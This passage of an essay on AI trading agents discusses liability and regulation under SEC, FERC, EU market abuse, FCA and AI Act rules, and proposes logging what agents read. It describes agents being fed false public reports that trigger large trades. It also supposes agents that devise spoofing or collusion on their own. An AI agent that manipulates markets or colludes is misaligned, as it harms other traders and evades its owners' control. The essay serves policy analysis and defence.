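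The deceived firm did not intend to mislead anyone, so it would probably not be guilty of manipulation. It could still have broken its duty to control its software. The SEC did not need to prove that Knight meant to disrupt the market, only that its controls were inadequate. A regulator could similarly ask why a firm let its agent spend $1.1 million because of a report from an anonymous account. Published experiments have now shown how easily such reports can change an agent's decisions, so the firm would find it harder to claim it could not have foreseen the problem.

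American electricity sellers have another duty that does not depend on intent. Companies that FERC allows to sell at market prices break its rules if they give grid operators false or misleading information, unless they took reasonable care to prevent it. If an agent read a false fuel price and passed it to the operator as its plant's cost, the owner's liability would depend on what it had done to check the price.

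Existing rules are hardest to apply when an agent works out a manipulative strategy by itself. Joseph A. Hall (2026), a lawyer, argues that securities law often assumes an identifiable human who made a decision, formed an intent and stayed in control. He had earlier treated two situations as hypothetical: a system that develops a manipulative strategy no human designed, and systems that coordinate without any agreement between their owners.

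One reply is to look at what people did once they had reason to know what the agent was doing. Suppose an agent places thousands of large orders and cancels nearly all of them just before they would trade. Its owner may not know this at first. But if the firm's surveillance software reports the pattern and the owner leaves the agent running because it is profitable, a court could call that reckless. This argument is weaker when nobody could recognise the strategy from the orders.

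Another reply is that intent is not always necessary. Under the EU's market abuse rules and REMIT, orders can count as manipulation if they give, or are likely to give, a misleading signal about supply, demand or price. Regulators can therefore penalise a firm for its agent's spoofing without proving that anyone planned it, although criminal cases under the market abuse rules generally require intent. However, a test based on effects has to leave room for honest mistakes. An agent that buys shares because of a false report helps create a false price, but its order is real and its owner has a legitimate reason to trade.

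A third approach makes named people responsible for the agent. According to Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall warned in 2024 that heads of trading would be held responsible if AI trading systems went wrong. Personal responsibility encourages firms to supervise their agents, but a manager who took every reasonable precaution might still have a good defence. The firm could then keep a profit its agent made at other traders' expense, unless a rule like PJM's took it back regardless of intent.

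Regulators disagree about how much new law they need. Breeden said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a human could not realistically approve everything agents do. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* described this as a possible change of direction for the Bank, which had for years called existing rules sufficient. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British markets, told a parliamentary committee in October that it was not yet asking for new powers over AI, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

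US Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned in November of herding, and of collusion and manipulation by self-learning algorithms, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. But the Federal Reserve supervises banks, while the SEC and CFTC write most of the rules for trading in securities and futures.

### Checking what an agent reads

Most of these rules and proposals deal with orders or the people behind them. Order limits, price bands and kill switches work the same way whether the agent's information is true or false. The FCA plans a framework for financial agents that covers their identity, the authority their owners give them, accountability and the execution of transactions. The framework could show who deployed the agent that bought 100,000 shares, but not why the agent treated the takeover as real.

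The need for such a framework is growing. Business Quarter reports that among the 105 firms that answered the full version of a British survey published in October, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover all kinds of financial work, not just trading, and Legal 500 notes that they describe only the firms that took part.

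The FCA also plans to extend major-incident reporting to significant AI failures and near-misses, which could reveal false inputs. If an agent tried to buy because of false information and a limit blocked the order, the firm could still have a near-miss to report, even though it lost nothing. Several such reports in one week might expose an attack that no single firm had recognised.

RTS 6 protects some inputs by requiring firms to test their defences against hackers every year. Those tests could find a weakness that lets someone alter a private price feed. They would not stop an attacker from misleading an agent with a false post on a public website, because the attacker does not need to break into the firm's systems.

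The EU's AI Act goes further and will require makers of high-risk systems to guard, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Act's list of high-risk uses leaves out securities trading, though it includes safety components in the supply of electricity, a category that might cover some grid software but probably not an ordinary bidding agent.

A rule on inputs could require an agent to verify the source of a report before making a large trade. In the takeover example, the agent would look for a company announcement and could buy only a small number of shares until it found one. The rule could also require the agent to check independent feeds, though two news services that repeat the same post should count as one source. Both measures would make the agent slower to act on true news, so a firm has little reason to adopt them unless its rivals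 do too.

Firms could log what an agent reads without slowing it down. European firms already have to identify the algorithm behind an investment decision when they report a trade, but a regulator cannot see from the report which headline or forecast the algorithm used. A useful log would record each item the agent read, its source and arrival time, the model version, and the decision that followed.

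Storing a log of what an agent reads would cost little. An agent that read 10,000 items a day at five kilobytes each would produce 50 megabytes a day, or about 63 gigabytes over five years of trading. The owner would have to keep the log where the agent could not change it, and store web pages in their original form.

A log could help a deceived firm show that it had acted on a false report, and help investigators find other agents that had read the same one, but it cannot prevent the first bad trade. If the agent had devised the scheme itself, the log might contain no false report, which would give investigators a reason to examine the agent's training and goals.
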